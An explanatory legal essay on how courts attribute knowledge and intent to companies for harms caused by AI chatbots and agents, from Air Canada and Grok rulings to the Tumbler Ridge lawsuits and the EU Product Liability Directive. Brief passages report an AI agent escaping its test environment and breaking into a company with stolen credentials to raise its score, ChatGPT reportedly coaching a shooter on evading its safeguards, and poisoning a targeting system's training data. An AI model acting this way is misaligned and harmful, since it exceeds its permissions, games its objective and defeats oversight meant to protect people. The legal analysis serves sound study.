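Because the claim was for negligence, the tribunal did not have to find that anyone knew the chatbot's answer was wrong. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but did not say what the airline should have done differently. Air Canada had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. In practice, the ruling comes close to making a company liable for any wrong answer its chatbot gives. The Georgia judge in the Walters case refused to impose that kind of liability on OpenAI. One difference between the cases is that Air Canada was informing its own customer about its own fares.

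In a case that became public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against a user who had sued the company that ran a Chinese chatbot. The chatbot had given him wrong information about a university campus. When he objected, it repeated the error and generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that the chatbot had no legal personality and could not make a promise of its own, and that the output did not express the company's intention. It also dismissed his negligence claim, because the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable technical precautions, and he had not proved a loss.

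Neither chatbot was a separate legal person, but one company paid and the other did not, largely because they had deployed their chatbots for different purposes. Air Canada used its chatbot to tell customers about fares, while the Chinese company had not offered its chatbot as a way to settle claims. If the travel agency's booking agent promised the Oslo customer a refund, the outcome would be harder to predict, because refunds are part of a travel agency's business.

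German courts have avoided the question of knowledge by asking whose statement a chatbot's output is. In August 2025 the chatbot Grok posted on the social network X that the campaign group Campact got a large share of its funds from the federal budget. Campact denied receiving any state money. Hamburg's regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) ordered the operator of Grok's account to stop making the claim or face a fine of up to 250,000 euros. The published order is anonymised, but heise online's *LG Hamburg* identifies the company as xAI.

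The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on the account, even though an AI had written the post. If anything, users would give the post more weight because Grok described its statements as based on facts. The order is interim, and xAI offered no evidence that the claim was true. German law doesn't require fault for an order to stop, so Campact did not have to prove what anyone at xAI knew. It would usually have to prove fault to obtain damages.

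In the Munich judgment of 28 May 2026 on Google's AI Overviews, whether Google's knowledge mattered depended on whether the summaries counted as its own content. Google argued that it only displayed information from other websites and was therefore liable only after notice of an obvious violation. Two publishing companies had complained by letter and email on 2 February about summaries linking them to fraud. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. Three weeks later it asked for more information. If Google's knowledge had been the test, the parties would have argued over whether those messages were clear enough. But the court treated the summaries as Google's own, so Google could not rely on the protections for hosting services and search engines, according to the published headnotes (LG München I, 2026).

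### Rules that settle attribution in advance

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national legislation. Between the parties to a contract, an automated system's action is attributed according to the procedure they have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A party cannot escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. Under this rule, the travel agency could not disown a ticket purchase by arguing that no one had predicted it.

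An optional article softens the result. The other side may not rely on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or could reasonably be expected to have known that the user did not expect it. A court could use this article to reach Mance's outcome in a case like *Quoine*. But the court would still have to decide what the other side knew, and if the other side was also using software, it would again have to choose whose knowledge counts and at what time.

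California addressed harm more generally in AB 316, a 2025 statute that took effect in January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the argument that the tribunal understood Air Canada to be making.

A defendant can still present evidence that its system did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly or wholly at fault. The foreseeability argument may be hard to separate from the forbidden defence, because "the agent did something nobody could have predicted" relies on much the same facts. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim. If Starbuck's case were in California, AB 316 would not relieve him of proving actual malice, and Google could still argue that none of its staff knew.

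### Crime and the innocent agent

Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through someone who is not to blame. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave poison to the child's nurse and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, and a five-year-old boy later gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder, even though the poison reached the baby in a way she had not planned. Lawyers call the boy an innocent agent. The *Model Penal Code* similarly holds liable anyone who has the mental element of an offence and "causes an innocent or irresponsible person" to carry it out.

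Software is not a person under the Code, so a prosecutor would more naturally call it a tool, with much the same result. Someone who instructs an AI agent to empty a stranger's bank account is guilty of theft even if the agent found a method the thief had never heard of.

The doctrine of innocent agency treats the AI's act as the human's, but the human must still have had any intention the offence requires. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes an AI agent whose operators had switched off its safety controls to measure its hacking ability. The agent escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into an unrelated company, apparently to raise its score. The operators wanted a high score, not a break-in, so innocent agency would not make them guilty of an offence that requires intent. A prosecutor could consider recklessness if the offence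 allows it and the operators were aware of the risk.

*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) separates crimes committed *with* AI from crimes committed *by* AI. In one scenario, a specialist corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that the enemy will bomb hospitals. This is a crime with AI, and the specialist's intent is clear. In another, a general deploys an autonomous weapon that has previously mistaken civilians for fighters, and it destroys a school. The general took a known risk, but international courts have generally required more than that for most crimes. Some scholars would accept knowledge that the result "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which a record of occasional errors may not prove.

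Coco also discusses "hard AI crimes", in which the harm cannot be traced to any human wrongdoing. Some scholars see these as the best argument for punishing the AI itself. Coco sides with the majority who reject the idea, because software lacks the awareness that criminal law requires and cannot suffer punishment. If no human has the required mental element either, nobody is guilty.

### Following the human decisions

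Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, argues that human intention is present at every stage of current systems. Someone always chooses what a machine learning system will be trained to optimise, and people make further choices at each later stage. In his view, a court should trace these choices, determine which caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and divide liability accordingly. The table applies his five layers to the Oslo booking, using decisions that the companies might have made.

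| Layer | Who decides | Possible decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Software company | Reward completed bookings | Training plans |
| 1. Training | Software company | Give higher grades to answers that end in a sale | Instructions to graders, test results |
| 2. Deployment | Travel agency | Let the agent pay without asking the customer about visas | Prompts, permissions |
| 3. Use | Customer | Ask for the cheapest flight | Chat log |
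| 4. Oversight | Travel agency | Ignore earlier complaints about visas | Complaint records |

Hilbert compares sampled outputs to rolls of a die. A manufacturer who sells a die with only one face knows what every roll will show. One who sells a fair six-sided die chooses the probabilities but not the result, and is responsible for the risks those probabilities create. Likewise, an AI company chooses the process that makes some of a chatbot's words more likely than others, though not the words themselves. This fills part of the gap in *Quoine*, because a court can ask what the company knew about the range of likely outputs without finding an instruction behind any one of them.

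Hilbert supposes that rolling the same number on a die five times in a row would cause damage. He puts the chance at 0.01 per cent, which is roughly right for one particular number, but the chance for any number is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08 per cent. If a million customers each roll five times, about 770 will suffer damage. The manufacturer can be practically certain that some customers will be harmed, without knowing which. This resembles "knowledge" on a literal reading of the *Model Penal Code*, but courts do not treat large carmakers as murderers, even though every one of them knows that some of its cars will kill people. Courts usually ask whether the risk was justified and whether the company took proper care, which are questions of recklessness and negligence.

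Hilbert's use of "intention" has a weakness, because an engineer who deliberately trains a model to predict the next token does not thereby intend a false statement about Robert Starbuck. Hilbert accepts that nobody needs to have intended the specific output, and grades responsibility by what each party "knew or should have known". For most AI harms, that is the test of negligence. His layers are more useful for finding defendants and evidence than for proving a mental element.

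The more serious objection is that many small decisions may leave no one culpable, which Coco calls the "problem of many hands". Imagine that ten people at four companies each make a choice that adds one dangerous answer per 100,000 conversations. Each choice may be reasonable given what that person knew. Together they add ten dangerous answers per 100,000 conversations, and perhaps none of the ten people knew the total. Courts can attribute employees' knowledge to their company, but they don't normally combine the knowledge of separate companies.

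Hilbert concedes that existing law makes it difficult to prove each party's share. He suggests borrowing from US toxic waste rules, which make each contributor liable for its share of the clean-up costs unless it can show otherwise, or from the pooled funds that compensate people for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents. He also proposes presuming that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, so the company would have to prove it took adequate care.

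Under these proposals, an injured person could receive compensation without anyone having to prove intention. The proposals would not help a prosecutor who has to prove that a particular defendant had the required state of mind.

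## Establishing what a company knew

The defendant in most AI cases is a company, which has no mind. Courts have still attributed states of mind to companies for more than a century, by treating certain people, records or practices as showing what the company knew or intended. Judges and legislators designed most of these methods for work done by human staff, and the methods produce different results when software did the work.

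Suppose the travel agency's booking agent also handles complaints. Over six months, 400 customers write that border officials turned them away for lacking a visa nobody had mentioned. The agent apologises, files each message in a folder labelled "visa problems", and keeps selling the same routes. No employee opens the folder. A prosecutor then charges the agency under a statute that makes it a crime to "knowingly" sell a journey the customer cannot lawfully complete.

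### The senior person as the company's mind

The leading English case is *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, which the House of Lords decided in 1971. A Tesco branch advertised washing powder at a reduced price. When the reduced packets ran out, an assistant put out full-price ones, and the branch manager failed to notice. A customer paid too much, and Tesco was prosecuted. The statute gave a defence to a business that had taken all reasonable precautions and could show that "another person" was at fault. The judges held that the branch manager was another person, because only those who controlled the company, such as its directors, counted as the company itself. Lawyers call these people the company's "directing mind and will".

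This rule favours large companies, whose directors are rarely close to the events. Parliament loosened it in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A company now commits a listed economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the company's activities, so the head of a large division could qualify. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the senior manager rule to all offences.

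An AI system is neither a director nor an individual, so under both versions the travel agency knew about the visa problem only if someone senior had heard of it. If anything, the agency is safer than Tesco was, because Tesco's branch manager might have told head office.

### Employees, one at a time or added together

US federal law holds companies criminally liable in more cases. Under *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), a company is liable for a crime that any employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the employee is junior or broke company rules. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) traces this rule to 1909, when the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Central railway and rejected the older view that corporations could not commit crimes. The *Model Penal Code* is narrower. For most offences,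 it requires that the board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime.

If a clerk at the travel agency had read the folder and kept the routes on sale, a federal prosecutor could attribute the clerk's knowledge to the agency. But nobody read the folder, and the prosecutor can't substitute the agency's software for the clerk because software is not an employee.

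Sometimes the relevant knowledge is divided among several employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by handing one teller several cheques for less than $10,000 each. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, and this bank did not report these. The trial judge told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second employee another part and a third employee the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so.

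The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The offence also required wilfulness, which the court found in evidence such as the bank's flagrant indifference to its reporting duties. There was also evidence that individual employees knew about the requirement, so the bank might have lost even if the court had not added employees' knowledge together.

Later courts have resisted the idea. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a government contractor had certified that it had no conflicts of interest. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., set aside a verdict under the False Claims Act because the jury could have combined innocent knowledge from several employees, none of whom knew the certification was false. The court thought this would punish a loose form of constructive knowledge that Congress had not covered. The objection is even stronger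 for intent, because combining harmless facts known to different employees does not show that any of them formed a plan.

Software weakens this objection in one respect, because a booking database can hold a customer's nationality, the route and the visa rules together, while employees in different departments may never share what they know. But the rule in *Bank of New England* combines employees' knowledge, and a court would need a further reason to count the contents of a database.

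### Culture and systems

Australia's federal Criminal Code gives prosecutors two ways to establish a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness without finding an individual who had that state of mind. They can show that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. "Corporate culture" includes any attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice within the relevant part of the company.

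Prosecutors have seldom relied on these provisions, partly because culture is hard to prove. It may be easier to prove in an automated business. The travel agency's practice of letting complaints pile up unread, for example, is visible in its access logs. But the Code attributes only the acts of employees, agents and officers to a company, so a court would first have to accept that a sale by software was the agency's own act.

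Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, goes further with a theory called "systems intentionality". On this view, a company's intentions are found in the systems it adopts and keeps running. A court examines how the system works and what it tends to bring about, then infers what the company was trying to do.

*Productivity Partners v ACCC*, which Australia's High Court decided in 2024, illustrates the use of such evidence. A college sold online courses to students who paid with government loans. Its recruiters had sometimes signed up people who were unsuitable or did not understand the debt. The college had two safeguards: staff phoned new students to check that they wanted the course, and it withdrew inactive students before the debt became due. In 2015 it dropped both. Enrolments rose sharply, and many people owed money for courses they never started. Because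 the college already knew what the safeguards prevented, its decision to remove them was strong evidence of its state of mind. The college, its parent company and an executive all lost their appeals.

The judgment supports Bant's general approach, but it came from a civil case about unconscionable conduct, which does not require proof that a company set out to exploit anyone. A criminal court might require more proof. In *GEMA v Suno*, a copyright case covered later, a German court inferred intent from a company's control of its algorithm.

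Bant's theory suits software because a program is a system with a traceable history. In the travel agency's case, a court could point to the missing visa question, the automatic apologies and the decision to send complaints to a folder nobody read. But the theory risks making every bad result look intended. The missing question was probably an oversight on the first day, but after 400 complaints a court could more fairly call it a policy, if somebody at the agency had a real opportunity to notice.

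### Treating software as part of the corporate mind

In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that the law must sometimes treat companies as knowing the information on their servers and intending the decisions of their automated systems. He draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that a notebook can function as part of its owner's mind if the owner relies on it the way other people rely on memory. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis proposes treating an algorithm as a company's employee, for liability purposes, if the company has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefit from it.

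Either proposal would help the prosecutor, by treating the folder as part of the agency's memory or the booking agent as a member of staff who had read every complaint. But the second solves only the attribution problem. If an offence requires knowledge, the court still has to decide what it means for the algorithm to know something. Mukherjee and Chang avoid this question by using software's observable features as evidence about people, rather than treating the software as a member of staff. For instance, a system's safety features would show how much care its makers took.

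The first proposal has a different difficulty, which is its breadth. A large company's servers hold billions of facts that no one could find in time to act on. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to draw the line with a formula. Each procedure that a company could use to establish a fact gets a score:

*s* = (1 − *ε*) / (1 + *T*/*τ*)

*T* is the expected time or cost of the procedure, *τ* is a reference time that suits the context, and *ε* is the total error rate. If the errors are independent, the total is

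*ε* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *v*)

where *r* is the error rate in retrieving documents, *g* in generating an answer from them, and *v* in checking it. The company's score for the fact is the best score among its available procedures. If it reaches a threshold set for the legal context, the company counts as knowing the fact.

Suppose the reference time is one hour, and an AI search of the complaints takes one minute. With error rates of 5, 3 and 2 per cent, the total error is 9.7 per cent and the score is about 0.89. A clerk who made no mistakes but needed 160 hours to read paper files would score about 0.006. The formula thus fits the sensible intuition that ignorance is harder to excuse when a company could have found the answer in a minute.

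Perrier maps the score onto the traditional mental elements. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a sufficiently good procedure, and constructive knowledge if it could have run one but did not. It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoids a cheap and reliable check while aware of a high probability that the fact exists. It is reckless if it relies on a procedure it knows is unreliable, and negligent if it fails to build adequate procedures.

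Perrier also proposes that companies document error rates with a safety margin. If a tool makes mistakes in 2 per cent of 1,000 independent test cases, one standard formula gives 95 per cent confidence that its true error rate is below 5.9 per cent. Courts could use such records even if they rejected the rest of the theory.

The formula isn't ready for use in deciding cases. Perrier leaves the thresholds for future research, and the score depends heavily on the reference time, *τ*. If *τ* is one minute instead of one hour, the score for the AI search falls from 0.89 to 0.45. The only test was a small simulation with 62 invented documents and simulated search times.

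The score also measures the quality of a search, and one of Perrier's examples confuses that quality with the search's result. In the example, a medical device company has reliable monitoring software, which reports that 0.1 per cent of the company's devices fail, double the permitted rate. Perrier concludes that the score for the statement "the device is safe" is very low. But under the formula, a fast and accurate procedure scores highly whatever it finds. The company knows of the defect because a good procedure found it.

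| Method | What a court looks for | The unread visa folder |
|---|---|---|
| Directing mind (*Tesco*) | A director or equivalent who knew | No knowledge |
| Senior manager (UK, 2023) | A senior manager who committed a listed offence | No knowledge |
| *Respondeat superior* (US) | Any employee who committed the offence on the job | No knowledge, until one employee reads it |
| Collective knowledge (*Bank of New England*) | Pieces of knowledge spread among employees | Knowledge only if staff held the pieces |
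| Corporate culture (Australia) | A practice that tolerated the offence | Possible, from the practice of not reading |
| Systems intentionality (Bant) | What the company's system tends to bring about | Likely after many complaints |
| Extended mind or employed algorithm (Diamantis) | Information and decisions in the software | Knowledge |
| Knowledge score (Perrier) | A quick, reliable way to find out | At least constructive knowledge |

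### How much a flag proves

AI companies more often hold guesses than real complaints like those in the visa folder. Many scan conversations with classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a text is to belong to a category such as "planning violence" and flag it if the estimate is high enough. Whether a company knows what its classifier flagged depends partly on how often the flags are right.

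A hypothetical service has 10 million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 contains a real threat. Its detector flags 90 per cent of real threats (its sensitivity) and leaves 99 per cent of harmless conversations unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 100,890 | 9,899,110 | 10,000,000 |

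Only 900 of the 100,890 flags, or 0.9 per cent, are correct. Harmless conversations are so common that even a 1 per cent error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. A flag still raises the probability of a threat from 0.01 per cent to 0.9 per cent. That is a good reason to look more closely, but it falls far short of the awareness that actual knowledge requires.

Perrier's score can mislead here. The detector is wrong about 100,090 of the 10 million conversations, an overall error rate of 1 per cent. If the detector works almost instantly and a court uses that error rate, the score is 0.99, even though more than 99 per cent of the flags are false. Perrier's advice on calibration would partly fix this. When a calibrated program reports 80 per cent confidence, it is right about 80 per cent of the time. A calibrated detector would give these flags an average probability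 of 0.9 per cent, which is too low to be mistaken for knowledge.

Repeated flags can be much stronger evidence than a single flag, but only if their errors are unrelated. Suppose a second detector with the same accuracy but different blind spots checks the flagged conversations. It would flag 810 of the real threats and about 1,000 of the harmless conversations, so 45 per cent of the conversations flagged twice would be real threats. After a third such detector, about 99 per cent would be. Repeated flags from one detector add far less. A novelist who spends weeks on a story about a school shooting might receive hundreds of flags, all for the same mistaken reason. Repetition does mean, however, that a single human review could resolve many flags at once.

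Human review changes the legal position. An employee who reads a conversation and concludes that it is a credible threat has actual knowledge of what the user wrote and is aware of a risk. Under *respondeat superior*, the company is treated as aware of that risk too. This awareness suggests recklessness rather than knowledge, because the *Model Penal Code* requires practical certainty for knowledge of a result, and few reviewers could be that certain of a future killing.

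Review also takes a lot of staff time. At five minutes each, the 100,890 flags would take about 8,400 hours. If the 10 million conversations were one day's traffic, the company would need about 1,050 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Users may also object. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because outside companies review conversations without users' consent.

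Part of *Walters v. OpenAI*, the Georgia radio host's defamation suit, also depended on the difference between knowing that a system makes errors and knowing about a particular error. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT made mistakes, but this did not prove actual malice, because Walters had no evidence that anyone there knew the statement about him was false or probably false. His case would have been stronger if he had complained to OpenAI, as Starbuck did to Google, and ChatGPT had then repeated the statement.

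### What OpenAI is alleged to have known

Three sets of proceedings against OpenAI test these distinctions. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after his suicide. Their complaint alleges that the company's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, adds that no meaningful intervention followed. OpenAI has denied that it caused the death, saying that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use.

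If the figures are correct, they prove that OpenAI's software assigned those scores, but not that an employee saw them. The 377 flags also came from one person's conversations, so they are not 377 independent findings. But failing to arrange a review is much harder to defend after such a long pattern of flags than after one, which helps a claim based on constructive knowledge or negligence. Similar suits by other families were still under way in San Francisco on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Many such suits also include product liability claims, which the next section covers.

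The lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, involve stronger evidence of human knowledge. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI said that its systems for detecting misuse had identified her account about eight months earlier, and that it banned her without telling the police (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it learned of only after the shooting (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

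The remaining claims are allegations in lawsuits. Seven families sued in April, and people who were at the school filed 30 more complaints in September. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators reviewed the flagged conversations, judged them a credible threat of gun violence against real people, and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that company leaders overruled the investigators. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), the plaintiffs call this a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone. Those who sued in September blame the team led by Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision, and denied that public relations played any part.

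If the plaintiffs prove their account, nobody will need a theory of machine knowledge, because people read the conversations, formed a view and passed it to their superiors. A US court could attribute the investigators' awareness to OpenAI, and if senior executives made the decision, the case might satisfy even the *Tesco* rule. The plaintiffs would still have to show what those people were aware of. A credible threat in June 2025 is good evidence that they saw a risk, but weaker evidence that OpenAI *knew* she was planning this attack.

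Knowledge also creates no liability unless the law required the company to act on it. In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In a less heavily redacted filing that became public on 7 December, OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

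Those figures could help either side, because they suggest that the safeguards often worked but also mean that the software classified her requests as dangerous a great many times. The conversations will be important evidence. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep them all sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She has not ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

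The Florida attorney general's criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University was still under way in September 2026, according to Bond. The state filed a separate civil suit in June over the safety and marketing of ChatGPT. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in another civil case, OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

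A prosecutor would have to prove more than the civil plaintiffs. According to Just Security, aiding and abetting normally requires that the defendant meant the crime to succeed, and knowledge combined with indifference is not enough. It contrasts the convictions of executives at Backpage, a classified advertising website, with the case against the delivery company FedEx, which the government dropped. Backpage staff had edited prostitution advertisements and coached customers on getting past the site's moderation. FedEx had allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite official warnings, but it gave those pharmacies the same service as everyone else.

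On that comparison, OpenAI looks more like FedEx, since it offers ChatGPT to the general public and did not build its business around criminals. The detail of ChatGPT's help makes the comparison harder. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported that ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter how to get around its own safeguards, which resembles the coaching at Backpage, except that people did the coaching there. Diamantis's employed-algorithm proposal would attribute ChatGPT's answers to OpenAI as if an employee had written them, but the prosecutor would still have to show that somebody, or something, wanted the crime to succeed.

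Recklessness requires less, although juries may be reluctant to find it. Just Security cites Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that executives knew of the design flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted Ford.

### When a rule rewards not looking

Suppose a law treated a company as knowing about every threat its software flags. In the example above, the company with the detector would legally know about 900 real threats. A competitor with the same customers and no detector would legally know about none, even though it missed all 1,000. The cheapest way to comply would be to switch the detector off or raise its threshold until it flagged almost nothing.

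Two court rulings in the 1990s gave US online services a reason not to screen content. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe was not liable for defamation in a newsletter it carried but did not screen, because it neither knew nor had reason to know of the defamation. In 1995 a New York court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher, largely because Prodigy did screen what its users posted. Congress responded in 1996 with section 230, a statute that protects services when they moderate in good faith.

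Wilful blindness covers part of the problem. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Global-Tech's subsidiary had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to search for patents but didn't mention the copying. In Perrier's example, a regulator warns a financial firm about suspicious transactions, and a manager tells staff not to run a search that would take seconds.

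Wilful blindness is harder to show when a company never builds a detector. The company may know that some of its millions of users are planning violence, but it has no belief about any particular user. A single flag with a 0.9 per cent chance of being right doesn't change this, because 0.9 per cent is not a "high probability". Wilful blindness becomes plausible once a company has a specific warning, such as a reviewer's report or a letter from a relative, and someone orders staff to stop looking.

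The opposite mistake is to punish every missed warning so heavily that companies report everything. Police would receive about 112 reports for each real threat, and armed officers would visit innocent people. Edelson PC's page mentions the concern that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrive unannounced.

A better rule would attach a different consequence to each stage. One flag would require the company to keep a record and have software or a person check it, but would not create a presumption that anyone knew anything. Repeated or high-confidence flags would set a deadline for human review. A company that missed the deadline would have constructive knowledge of whatever a competent reviewer would have found. A reviewer's conclusion would count as the company's actual knowledge of the risk, even if someone later overruled the reviewer. The rule would also have to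 require large providers to run a detector and measure how many threats it misses. Otherwise, only companies that chose to look for threats would carry the legal risk, which would reward not looking.

SB 243, a California statute on companion chatbots enacted in 2025, imposes extra duties on an operator for a user whom the operator "knows is a minor". These include a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human, and reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The statute does not settle whether an operator knows a user's age when a child types "I'm 14" and only the software processes the message. The question is practical, since Judge Corley noted that the Tumbler Ridge shooter had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor. The operator would probably not count as knowing under *respondeat superior*, but it would under Diamantis's approach. An operator that never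 checks ages has the best chance of avoiding the duties.

California took a different approach in another 2025 statute, AB 1043, which applies from 2027. Phones and computers will send apps a signal with the user's age bracket, and a developer that receives the signal "shall be deemed to have actual knowledge" of that bracket, even if the developer wilfully ignores the signal. Developers therefore gain nothing by leaving it unread. The signal's accuracy depends on the age that someone entered when setting up the device. If a false birth date puts the user in the wrong bracket, the law would still treat the developer as knowing that the user belongs in it.

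## Writing rules that need no proof of intent

A drafter can avoid most disputes about what a company knew by leaving knowledge out of the rule. Liability can depend on whether a product was safe enough, whether someone took reasonable care, or what effect a system had. These rules use mechanistic wording, and a court can apply them without deciding what any person or program was thinking.

Suppose a company sells an app that recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes and keeps learning from their blood sugar readings. After an update, it recommends twice the right dose to a user, who spends a week in hospital. No engineer intended or foresaw this. A prosecutor would struggle to prove purpose, knowledge or recklessness, but the user may still have a good claim for compensation.

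### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin would extend this approach to much of the law. They describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and want courts to hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards, which measure conduct against an outside benchmark such as reasonable care. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, a court would instead ask whether those who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of a financial adviser who must put a client's interests first, a company that uses software to give the advice would have to meet the same standard, so that it could not reduce its duties by replacing an employee with a program.

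Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why the law considers people's mental states. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in a case about online threats to prove that the defendant had some awareness of how threatening his words were. Without that requirement, cautious people might censor themselves for fear of a mistake. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into censoring itself.

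Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. Someone asks a chatbot to list a man's crimes, and it invents some, complete with dates. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot acted with actual malice. They prefer to compare it to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a language model does not investigate anything before it generates an answer. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test the system, keep updating it and warn users, though a warning would not excuse a poor design. Users would remain subject to ordinary defamation law. Ayres and Balkin would find actual malice if a user prompted a chatbot for damaging claims about a public figure without caring whether they were true.

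Under this approach, Robert Starbuck would not need to find a Google employee who knew the statements about him were false. He could argue that a reasonable company would have checked accusations of crime against a source before displaying them. But the actual malice rule comes from the US Constitution, so a legislature cannot replace it with negligence unless a court accepts that the reasons for the rule do not apply to software.

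That is debatable, because the companies behind the programs can still be frightened. If every false sentence about a politician might lead to a lawsuit, a company's easiest safeguard is to make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not excuse a malicious human speaker just because an audience wanted to listen. This is true, but the actual malice rule also protects accurate statements that a nervous publisher would otherwise cut, and readers lose those statements whether the publisher uses journalists or software. A standard of reasonable care reduces this problem but does not remove it.

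Ayres and Balkin would also let courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. This is the weaker half of their proposal. It makes no difference in the defamation example, where they would judge the company by its care anyway, but it could make other laws too broad. Under a statute that punished intentional deception, for example, a court applying the presumption would treat every foreseeable chatbot error as a deliberate lie.

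### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by their defective products even if no one proves they were at fault. It covers products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. Software is a product under Article 4, whether it runs on a phone or is supplied over the internet. The provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

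Information is not a product, and this could matter a great deal for chatbots. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the previous directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The insulin app is more like a faulty thermometer, because it calculates a dose for one patient from her own readings. A general chatbot that answers a question about insulin falls between the newspaper and the app, and its provider will probably rely on *Krone*.

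Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider what the public at large may expect, as well as the product's "ability to continue to learn" after the sale. A recital explains that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes, whereas in *Quoine*, the trading case from Singapore, the programmer's failure to foresee the trades helped his company. A manufacturer also can't escape liability by listing every conceivable danger in its terms of use, since a warning doesn't make a defective product safe.

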